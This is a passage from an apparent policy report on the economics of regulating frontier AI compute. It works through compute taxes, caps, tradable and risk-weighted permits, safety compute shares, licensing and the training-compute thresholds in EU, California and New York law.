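The model also leaves out several things that a real price rise would change. Developers cannot enter or leave, although expensive compute might drive out the weaker ones. The prize is fixed, so nobody gains from a better AI system except by beating a rival. If performance is valuable in itself, a developer with nearly free compute may keep pursuing it even without competition, and the very large subsidy may fail. Finally, everyone chooses only once, so safety researchers learn nothing from a delay. This biases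 the model against scarcity if they need time more than anything else.

There is little evidence on θ itself. Jensen and colleagues cite early work on language models, including Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that helpfulness and harmlessness improved in similar ways as models grew. This suggests that α and β may be close, in which case more expensive compute helps if θ is above about 1, but it provides little evidence on whether θ is above 1. The tests also measured harmful answers from a chatbot, which is a different problem from a model that can deceive its testers.

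Researchers disagree about whether safety research depends on more capable models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* contrasts the belief that safety research advances along with capabilities with a "capability-independent safety hypothesis", which holds that much of the important work needs only theory or older models such as GPT-2, and that stronger models mainly add dangers such as deception. The first view implies a low θ and the second a high one. Each could be right at a different stage, since θ may change as models improve. A regulator who relies on price alone has to guess at θ, because nobody has determined its value.

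### Minimum shares for safety and customers

The bet matters less if the regulator can also control how developers split compute between safety and performance. Suppose the developer in the table above began with 20% of its compute on safety and 80% on performance. If it keeps all its compute but raises the safety share to 40%, its odds improve from 4:1 to 7.5:1 when θ is 2, and to 6.1:1 when θ is 0.5. If a rule also held performance compute constant, every additional chip would go to safety and improve the odds whatever θ was.

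*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which defends a plan for an international slowdown, uses similar reasoning. It treats the amount of relevant safety effort as more important than the length of the slowdown, and favours continued growth in compute as long as countries coordinate.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a rule of this kind for American developers. Each would have to use at least, say, 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate coding, and suggests trying a lower safety minimum before then. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a conditional version. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies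 to move resources from the riskiest research into customer services or safety work.

The two minimums work better together than a safety minimum would alone. In Gan's race model, developers who had to spend more on safety took the compute from customers and put everything else into capability research. A customer minimum blocks that response and lets companies keep earning revenue. It also creates a loophole, because work for customers can feed back into research. For example, a friendly outside company could use the model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

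The group acknowledges that fixed shares slow progress at the wrong time. Most of the extra months come while models are still relatively weak, but the danger is greatest near the end, when AI help with safety research is also most valuable.

### Who should give up the compute

Extra safety compute has to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources using the race model's scenario, in which a developer at full speed uses half its compute for capability research and 45% for customers. In this comparison, however, a regulator sets the shares for a single developer. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth, and no capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

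| Allocation | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 14.8% | 58% |
| Customers give up most of it early | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

Capability research keeps its 50% in all three rows, so progress does not slow. Early safety work helps most because what researchers learn reduces the danger at every later stage. Customers also lose less from it, since the developer's models and stock of chips are still modest. If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

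Moving compute to safety work from capability research removes about 25% more danger per unit than moving it from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time. But it also delays the finished models, and how much customers lose from the delay depends on how many of the research chips could serve them afterwards. If all of those chips could serve customers as soon as takeoff ends, they would lose a lot, so the safety compute should come from customers' share. If none could, some should come from capability research too. The break-even point is where customers would receive 63.5% of all compute after takeoff.

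This answer is sensitive to its assumptions. Once capability research uses more than 64% of the developer's compute, taking extra safety compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customer services, whatever happens to the chips later. Anthropic's filing for its share sale implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that a developer like this should get extra safety compute by slowing capability work. However, the other 73% includes free users and internal use, so research alone may fall below 64%. The valuation of customer services matters even more, because slightly different assumptions about how quickly extra service loses its value flip the answer in either direction.

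The fall from 75% to 51% also depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is. Gan sets that productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing, would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive, slowing capability research would by itself add danger, because the longer exposure to each risky model would outweigh the learning.

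The AI Futures Project's compute shares would slow progress much more. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 5% would stretch the 18-month takeoff to about 33 months. That 15-month delay is longer than the year or so the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up if American developers stopped altogether.

### Telling safety research from capability research

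A safety minimum achieves little if developers can relabel capability research to meet it. Much research serves both safety and capability. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and easier to sell.

The AI Futures Project would require developers to publish the code and results of everything they run on their safety compute, which avoids the need to classify each project. A company that used this compute for capability research would fund the work alone but share the benefit with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat even if an auditor could not classify the work.

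Publication would also make developers hesitate to use their production code in experiments, since rivals could read it, and tests on other code may reveal less about the models that matter. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, which would be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities. Some code, such as any that reveals a model's design, could stay secret with prior approval, and researchers could ask outside auditors for further exceptions. The minimum would rise towards 25% once the rules were producing safety results without much capability progress.

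A 5% minimum would require little change from at least one developer. Gan reports that Anthropic, using best-effort labels, estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. Research is only part of Anthropic's total compute, so the figure comparable to the 5% minimum is somewhat lower. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no minimum.

Even genuine safety research can speed up capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. This would in effect double the 5% that its rule allows for capabilities. By Gan's formula, takeoff would then last about 28 months instead of 33.

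Gan also tests what happens when a regulator must fix the shares before learning how safety research works. In ten versions where safety work did not advance capabilities, the chosen rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed split for each version, even though the productivity of safety research varied widely. Where safety work did advance capabilities, the gap reached 5.9 points. Such a regulator gains more from learning how much safety research speeds up capabilities than from measuring how productive it is.

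### Rules that reach only one layer

For many AI products, a frontier developer trains a general model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. A government might put the safety requirement on the specialist, which knows how people will use the product. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak requirement of this kind can make the final product less safe.

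In their model, the developer moves first and brings the technology to some level of safety, which the specialist can then raise. The two share the revenue, which grows with the final safety level, and each pays a cost equal to the square of its own contribution. Suppose they split the revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25 units of safety, so the final level is 0.50 and each earns a profit of 0.1875.

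Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49. The developer can stop contributing, because the specialist must make up the difference by law. Stopping saves the developer 0.0625 in costs and reduces its revenue by only 0.005. The specialist has to supply all 0.49, and its profit drops to 0.0049, which is still better than leaving the market. Final safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

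The loss can be much larger. By the paper's formulas, a requirement just above 0.375 reduces safety by almost a quarter in this example. Any requirement between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, while a lower one changes nothing and one slightly above 0.50 improves safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak requirement will backfire however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each receives a share.

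Regulating both companies solves the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles from its unregulated level and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have gained from doing more, but neither could rely on the other to follow through. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

Compute controls apply to the developer, which a rule covering only uses would exempt. In the model, safety is a single quantity that either the developer or the specialist can supply. This assumption fits problems such as bad medical advice, which the specialist can filter out. It does not fit a disaster that happens while the developer is still training the AI, because the specialist has no way to prevent it.

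## Choosing the instrument: caps, taxes, tradable permits, licences or subsidies

A government that wants less frontier training can limit how much compute developers use, charge them for it, or decide case by case who may go ahead. It can also subsidise the work it wants more of. Each approach requires the regulator to know different things and makes different people pay.

A hypothetical market with two developers, A and B, helps to compare these instruments. If a control adds p million dollars to the cost of each unit of compute, A uses 120 − p units a year and B uses 80 − p. Without a control they use 200 units a year in total, and the regulator wants to cut this to 100.

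A regulator could give developers A and B a quota of 50 units of compute each. One more unit would then be worth $70 million to A but only $30 million to B. If the quotas are tradable permits, B sells 20 of them to A and the price settles at $50 million each, so A uses 70 units and B uses 30. The 20 traded units are worth $400 million more to A than to B. A tax of $50 million a unit would lead to the same split.

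| Instrument | What the regulator must know | Who pays | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap for each developer | A safe amount for each one | Developers, by giving up compute | Whoever had the best use for more |
| Tax | The damage from an extra unit | Developers, on every unit they use | Anyone for whom compute is worth less than the tax |
| Tradable permits | A safe total | Developers who have to buy permits | Those who are outbid |
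| Licence | Whether each project is safe | Applicants, through testing and delay | Those who fail, or cannot afford to apply |
| Subsidy | Which work would not happen without it | Taxpayers | Nobody directly, though unsubsidised rivals fall behind |

Unlike the other instruments, subsidies increase the use of compute unless a cap or tax holds down the total. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidies can also make a race more dangerous, which is a reason to tie them to a result the government can check, such as a passed audit.

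### When a price beats a quantity limit

A tax and a cap can achieve the same result if the regulator knows how much developers want compute. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard analysis of what happens when it doesn't know.

Suppose each developer wants either 30 units more than the regulator expected or 30 fewer, with equal probability. Under a cap, total use stays at 100 and the permit price moves to $80 million or $20 million. Under a tax of $50 million, the price stays the same and total use moves to 160 or 40. The best total lies between the cap's result and the tax's, so neither instrument achieves it. Which one does worse depends on how quickly the damage from an extra unit rises as total use grows. In the next table, the 100th unit does $50 million of damage, and losses are measured against the best choice in hindsight.

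| Increase in damage with each successive unit | Average loss under the cap | Average loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 million | $600 million | $150 million |
| $0.5 million | $450 million | $450 million |
| $0.75 million | $360 million | $810 million |

The instruments tie in the middle row because the value of an extra unit to the developers also falls by $0.5 million with each unit they use. Weitzman's rule is that a price does better than a quantity limit when the marginal cost of restraint rises more steeply than its marginal benefit falls. "Marginal" refers to one more unit. The cost of restraint is what developers lose by giving up compute, and the benefit is the damage avoided. With both slopes written as positive numbers,

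advantage of the tax = σ² × (cost slope − benefit slope) / (2 × cost slope²)

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. In the top row this gives 900 × 0.25 / 0.5, or $450 million, which is the difference between the two losses.

Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula because it affects both instruments equally, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs. In AI the two are probably related, since a breakthrough that makes compute more profitable may also make it more dangerous. Suppose that whenever the value of a unit to developers rises or falls by $30 million, the damage it does rises or falls by the same amount. The best total is then always 100. The cap achieves this exactly, while the tax lets developers expand when they should hold back, and loses an average of $1,350 million even in the top row. Weitzman's version of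 the formula for this case favours quantity limits.

The case for taxes is stronger when there are many producers whose costs vary independently, because a single price leads those who can cut back most cheaply to cut back most. This case is weaker for frontier AI because there are only a few developers, and they buy similar chips and use similar methods, so unexpected changes in cost are likely to affect them together. Tradable permits also provide much of the benefit of having the developers who can cut back most cheaply do so.

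### Dangers that begin abruptly

Suppose disaster becomes likely once the two developers together use more than 110 units, and the regulator knows this. A cap of 100 units keeps them below that threshold. A tax would have to be $75 million to do the same when demand is high, but at that tax they would use only 15 units in total when demand is low. In Weitzman's terms, the benefit of restraint has a kink, which gives quantity limits a strong advantage.

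A cap can lose its advantage over a tax if the regulator doesn't know where the dangerous threshold is. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 160 units, and crossing it would cost $6 billion. Each unit in that range adds a 1 in 120 chance of crossing the threshold, so it does an expected $50 million of damage, however many units developers already use. A tax of $50 million per unit is therefore exactly right whether demand is high or low, while a cap of 100 units loses an average of $900 million.

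Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, describes the same effect for global warming, where uncertainty about the threshold "smears" the damage into a gradual rise. Pizer also simulated a danger with a known threshold. In one version, three degrees of warming costs the world 1.3% of its output and six degrees costs 45%. When damage was this steep, the best cap outperformed the best tax, but never by more than 10%, because either one avoided most of the catastrophe. Earlier simulations in which damage rose gently had found gains of nearly $350 billion from taxes and only $70 billion from caps.

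The caps did not do better partly because they limited emissions, while the damage came from temperature. The link between the two is uncertain, so a cap has to be very low to be safe. A compute cap has the same weakness, because better algorithms can make a model more dangerous without extra compute.

All these calculations need a probability for each possible outcome, and nobody has reliable ones for AI. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty*, argues that nobody has them for the climate either. Hill judges each policy by its expected result under the least favourable plausible probabilities, and finds conditions under which the best permits are strictly more efficient than the best taxes.

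For the largest training runs, the evidence tends to favour limiting quantity. Demand and danger probably rise together, and a regulator that can't reliably estimate the odds of harm has good reason to guard against the worst case. But the choice between a cap and a tax may matter less than it seems. Weisbach concludes that most of the claimed differences between carbon taxes and cap-and-trade systems, including those about tipping points, come from unjustified assumptions about design. For example, a tax of $50 million a unit that rose to $200 million once the total passed 100 units would work much like a cap.

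### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), proposes a permit market for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would identify these runs by their compute and signs of capability, cap the compute available to them, and require developers to hold permits. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier, so that developers with stronger safeguards needed fewer permits per unit of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the system, and money from permit auctions could pay for auditors in countries that lack them.

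Suppose the evaluators in the illustrative market require A to hold 1.5 permits per unit of compute. A's use falls from 70 units to about 46, and the permit price falls to $49 million. The compute is then worth about $1.07 billion more to A than the permits cost, compared with $2.45 billion at the normal weight. Earning the normal weight is therefore worth nearly $1.4 billion a year to A, which gives it a strong reason to invest in safeguards.

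It is an equally strong reason to put pressure on the evaluators. Christoph favours regulating compute partly because outsiders can verify a physical quantity, whereas regulating capabilities involves subjective judgement. The risk multiplier brings that judgement back. A mistake also changes the total compute used, because the two developers use 77 units when A has the higher weight and 100 when it has the normal one. If A's safeguards look good but don't work, A gets 24 more units of compute than it would with the higher weight.

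Christoph compares the multipliers to bank capital rules, which require a larger financial cushion for riskier assets, and acknowledges several difficulties. The regulator would have to decide which runs count as high-stakes, developers might split their work to avoid the rules, and the monitoring could become a tool for surveillance. The main evidence that such a market can work comes from carbon trading. The EU's system began with too many permits and a price crash, but the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47% since 2005. That figure includes reductions that had other causes, and the EU had years to correct its early mistakes.

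### Permits with other aims

A permit system can cover AI without slowing frontier development. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to reduce energy use and help smaller companies compete. They would limit the power that companies use to run models for customers, but exempt training because they think capping it would be harsh and harm research.

Each company would receive free allowances according to a formula:

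allowances = operations performed × benchmark energy per operation × assistance factor

The assistance factor lets the regulator favour some companies, such as those that use clean energy. With a factor of one, a company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough allowances for all its current operations. A company that uses 10% less energy per operation than the benchmark gets enough for about 11% more operations, or can sell the surplus.

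Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would perform fewer operations under their system, but the proof treats the company's allowance as fixed. In their full proposal, the allowance grows with the company's output, which weakens the incentive to cut back and makes the system more like an efficiency standard than a cap on computation. This suits their purpose, but it would do little for a regulator worried about a particular model.

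Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, uses permits on a larger scale. Governments would negotiate limits on robot production as well as on AI. Under the main provisions, quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the countries involved would cap their total production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and let companies trade the permits. The revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". The dividend matters as much as the cap because, according to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario.

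Growiec and colleagues show that these permits amount to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. The permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax because companies would have to buy them before building anything. They would spread the income from the machines more widely but leave ownership concentrated.

The rules would mainly cover specialised AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that one such chip, the H100, costs $40,000, so phones and ordinary laptops don't contain them. A permit to build a chip does not alone determine how its owner may use it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how to make compute visible to governments but has almost nothing on how they would decide which uses to allow. Governments could allocate the chips by auction, but they would still need a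 separate rule for dangerous training runs.

### When there are only a few buyers

A market for frontier training permits might have five or six participants, all of them rivals, so trade would work differently than in carbon markets, which have thousands.

If A knows that its purchases push up the price, it will buy fewer permits. The next table shows the result in the illustrative market if A does this and B accepts the going price.

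| How developers get the 100 permits | A uses | B uses | Price | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction in which neither tries to influence the price | 70 | 30 | $50 million | None |
| 50 each, with no trade | 50 | 50 | None | $400 million |
| Auction in which A holds back | 47 | 53 | $27 million | $544 million |
| 50 each free, then trade in which A holds back | 63 | 37 | $43 million | $44 million |

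A strategic buyer can make an auction less efficient than fixed quotas and cut the government's revenue from $5 billion to $2.7 billion. Giving the buyer some permits for free reduces the problem, because the buyer then has fewer left to buy and gains less from a low price.

In a race, A might hoard permits instead. The 30 units that B would use are worth $1.95 billion to B and $1.05 billion to A, so A would have to pay at least $900 million more than they are worth to it as compute. It would do so if getting ahead of B were worth more than that, and in Gan's model of the race a lead can be very valuable. A limit on how many permits one developer may hold would prevent this. Making unused permits expire would also discourage hoarding.

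Expiry also stops developers from saving permits for one very large training run. Carbon markets often let companies save permits for later years, and Bornstein and Bedi would allow the same. Carbon dioxide builds up slowly in the atmosphere, so delaying emissions by a year changes little. But a developer that saved 70 units a year for three years could use all 210 on a single run.

Even honest trade concentrates compute. In the basic example it increases A's share from 50 units to 70, which is efficient if a unit is equally dangerous wherever it is used. But if the danger depends mainly on the size of the largest run, the $400 million gain comes with a more dangerous model. Williams finds in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* that fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the things regulated are not perfect substitutes. Tradable quotas are never the most efficient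 choice when the benefit of restraint in one place doesn't depend on restraint in another. To limit the danger from concentration, a regulator could combine tradable permits with a fixed limit on the size of any one run.

The way permits are first distributed determines who pays. In a competitive auction at $50 million a permit, A and B would pay the government $5 billion a year. If the government gives the permits away, the developers keep that money. Bornstein and Bedi favour free allocation because companies might otherwise move abroad, which they call "AI leakage". In the example, A's net benefit is $2.45 billion a year under an auction and $4.95 billion with 50 free permits. If A could earn $3 billion a year abroad, it would leave under an auction but stay to receive the free permits.

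Free permits can also speed up the race before the system starts. Under "grandfathering", governments allocate permits according to past use. If the rule gives a developer one permit for every two units it used in the reference year, using 20 extra units that year earns it ten more permits, worth $500 million every year afterwards. A government using this method should pick a reference year that has already ended.

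### Taxes on chips, electricity and AI services

A compute tax avoids the problem of distributing permits. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, add that companies already know how to file and pay taxes, governments know how to audit them, and the US Congress can pass tax laws by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. They also note that the revenue could pay for AI regulators, who often lack money and technical staff.

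The American proposals that Faivre and Cen describe mostly address problems other than the dangers of frontier AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The best thing to tax depends on the harm. For example, a charge on electricity encourages efficiency, while a charge on reserved capacity encourages steadier demand.

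An electricity tax large enough to cover the cost of pollution would hardly affect frontier training. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposed tax of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. The 64-day training run in the earlier example, on 16,384 H100 chips, would use roughly 31 million kilowatt-hours before cooling, so the tax would be about $1.6 million, compared with $50 million for the chips alone at an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour.

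*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale. AI would be taxed where people use it instead of where companies host it, and existing methods of compute governance could help to enforce the tax. The surcharge is meant to protect government revenue and living standards from automation. It would encourage frontier development instead of slowing it, because it would make serving customers less profitable and leave research untaxed.

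A tax on the chips themselves would also fall on research. The economist Charles Jones has asked whether to tax GPUs, the chips used for AI, and spend the revenue on safety, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* estimates how much spending would be justified. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending around 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight.

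Pairing a GPU tax with safety spending has a clear advantage over the tax alone, because the spending adds safety work directly, whereas more expensive compute may or may not make developers safer. But the tax is poorly targeted, since most of it would probably fall on companies other than the leading developers. A charge on large training runs would avoid this problem but would be harder to collect than a tax on chip sales.

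Some economists think compute should be subsidised rather than taxed. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, applies the usual principle that a corrective tax should equal the harm an activity does to others, and notes that compute may benefit others instead. For instance, chip makers learn by producing, so today's buyers make chips cheaper for later ones, a benefit that would justify a subsidy. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that such a tax could slow innovation and weaken American competitiveness.

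These objections are strongest against a tax on all chips. The benefits Albrecht describes come from making and using chips in general, while the danger comes from a few very large training runs. A government could therefore subsidise chip production and tax the largest runs without contradicting itself.

### Licences when developers disagree about the danger

Taxes face a more serious problem if developers and regulators disagree about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that is more optimistic than society about the harm its AI might do. The developer first decides how many people can use the AI, learns something from the results, and then decides whether to release it fully.

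The government could tax the developer for any damage after it occurs. Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and might cause $200 billion of damage. The regulator puts the probability of damage at 1%, so it expects $2 billion of damage and opposes the release. The developer puts the probability at 0.1%, so it expects a tax bill of $200 million and goes ahead. If they agreed on the probability, the tax would lead the developer to make the decision the regulator wants.

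The government could instead estimate the damage itself and charge the developer in advance. This removes part of the problem, but an optimistic developer also underestimates its share of the harm and overvalues what early testing will reveal. To correct for this, the tax has to be higher for developers with more optimistic beliefs. Since nobody can observe those beliefs, an optimistic developer would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

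Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release its AI or must test it on a limited number of users. It then uses the test results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone having to know what the developer believes. More than 50 financial regulators already run similar trials, known as regulatory sandboxes.

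The result depends on the regulator's beliefs being the right ones to follow, because the model uses them to measure welfare. If the regulator is too pessimistic, good products never reach the market. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the race between developers. It assumes that harm grows with the number of users, so it doesn't cover a disaster during training, when an AI system has no users yet. A regulator could apply the same idea to training by approving a run up to a certain size, testing the system, and then deciding whether the run may continue.

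Other economists have reached different conclusions about taxes. Guerreiro and colleagues mention a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans in which a tax set in advance achieves the best outcome, though developers in that model have no private beliefs about the risk. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes work by MIT economists who found tax schemes ineffective at getting companies to adopt AI at the right speed. The economists suggested combining a tax with rules that limit the technology to low-risk sectors.

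The United States moved towards release licensing in 2026 without passing a licensing law. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

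This system has the power of a licence but lacks much of what makes a licence useful. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer that doesn't know the tests can't prepare for them, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally. The system also applies after training, when the developer has already spent the money and holds the model on its own computers. A training licence with published criteria would address both problems, though the regulator would have to judge a model before it exists.

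### Do controls protect the incumbents?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that it protects the companies it is meant to restrain. A large developer can afford lawyers, auditors and delays that would ruin a start-up, and has more influence over how officials write the rules. When an industry gains this kind of control over its regulator, economists call it regulatory capture. Faivre and Cen list political capture among the main risks of an AI tax. Bornstein and Bedi warn that compliance costs can keep small companies out, citing an estimate that companies in the EU spend up to $35,000 a year complying with the AI Act, before certification.

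For frontier companies, compliance costs are tiny compared with the price of chips. Bornstein and Bedi calculate that answering OpenAI's daily queries would take at least 120,000 H100s, which would cost $3.6 billion, or about 100,000 times the compliance bill. A rule that covers only the largest training runs will nearly always apply to companies that can already afford them. The danger to competition is greater if the threshold is too low, or if better algorithms allow small companies to build powerful models that the rules then cover.

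A tax grows with the amount of compute a company uses, and Faivre and Cen argue that small firms can often meet tax obligations without hiring a new compliance team. An auction makes incumbents pay the same price as newcomers. Suppose a third developer, C, with demand of 60 − p, enters the illustrative market. The permit price rises to about $53 million, and C buys about seven permits for $356 million. If A and B had received all 100 permits free, C would still pay that much, but A and B would have paid nothing and could refuse to sell to C at all. Reserving some permits for new companies or auctioning all of them would help.

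Licences are probably the easiest instrument for industry to capture, because officials judge each case separately and applicants hold much of the expertise. Published tests and outside evaluators reduce officials' discretion. But taxes and permits attract lobbying too. Weitzman noted that if an executive agency sets prices and the legislature sets quantities, the prices will be more flexible but may be more vulnerable to special interests. Lobbyists could win exemptions from a compute tax, or an initial permit cap too high to restrain anyone.

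Competition is also in tension with safety. In Gan's model, a race between two developers is less dangerous than one between three, so a control that kept out a third company could make the public safer. But Bornstein and Bedi fear that a small group of companies would gain unchecked power over everyone else, a danger Gan's model leaves out.

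## Setting the threshold: what to count and where to draw the line

Permits, taxes and licences for large training runs all need a definition of "large", as do the reporting rules that governments have already passed. Legislators have mostly defined it by training compute, with thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The threshold determines which developers the rules cover, and how easily a developer can stay below it depends on what counts towards it.

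### The lines now in law

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties apply from August 2025 and enforcement by fines begins in August 2026.

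The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow exceptions in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't rely on safeguards it has added. Because the model is compared with the best models of the day, this argument gets easier to make as those models improve. A model just over 10^25 FLOP uses about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

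American legislators chose a line ten times higher. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its models.

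New York's RAISE Act will apply the same two tests from January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which put the act into its current form, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement listing their main owners. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

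Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, as Keith (2026) noted on December 2 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. A pending House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses the 10^26 threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A similar Utah bill with the same threshold died in the state Senate this year after the White House opposed it.

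| Rule | Line | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None, but developers can contest the result | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Revoked January 2025 |
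| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 | Not settled | Before Congress |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first rule with a compute threshold. Its main threshold was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so at the time it covered only models that developers had yet to build. The EU chose a lower threshold, which GPT-4 had already passed. A much lower threshold would cover many more models. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues write that only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017 but more than 200 did by 2024, and that each additional model makes work for both the regulator and the developer.

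Both main thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, now cover more models than they did at first. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. It projected about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Exact counts are impossible because many developers keep their training compute secret. One company may have several of these models, so the number of regulated developers grows more slowly than the number of models.

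### Why developers cluster below a line

When fixed duties begin at a threshold, some developers have a reason to stay just under it. Suppose the duties cost $20 million regardless of the run's size (all figures here are illustrative). A developer planning a run 1.2 times the threshold would lose $15 million by shrinking it to fit, which is less than the duties cost, so it shrinks the run. A developer planning a run 1.5 times the threshold would lose $60 million by shrinking it, so it accepts the duties.

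If the loss rises in a straight line between those two cases, the break-even point is about 1.23 times the threshold. Developers shrink every run planned between 1 and 1.23 times the threshold to just below it, which economists call bunching. If the duties cost $40 million instead, the range with no runs extends to about 1.37 times the threshold.

The public loses information when this happens. A model at 99% of the threshold is almost as dangerous as one at 101%, but its developer reports nothing. The public would lose even more if developers made up for the missing compute with methods that the law doesn't count.

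A regulator can reduce bunching by phasing in the duties. If their cost started at zero and rose by $4 million for every 10% a run exceeded the line, the first developer would owe $8 million on its original plan. It might trim the run a little, but it would not give up $15 million to escape the duties entirely. Phasing in works for duties that can vary in amount, such as outside testing, but not for a notification, which a developer either files or doesn't. A compromise is to draw several lines, with smaller duties at each. Pistillo and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have required registration and benchmark tests for smaller models and a safety plan and permit for larger ones.

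The first developer may not need to shrink its run. Under the Commission's 30% margin of error, it could report a true figure of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP as 9.5 × 10^24, which falls below the EU's line. A developer could avoid the duties by choosing every uncertain assumption in its own favour, provided it could defend the result as its best judgement. In the example, this margin covers the whole range that bunching would empty.

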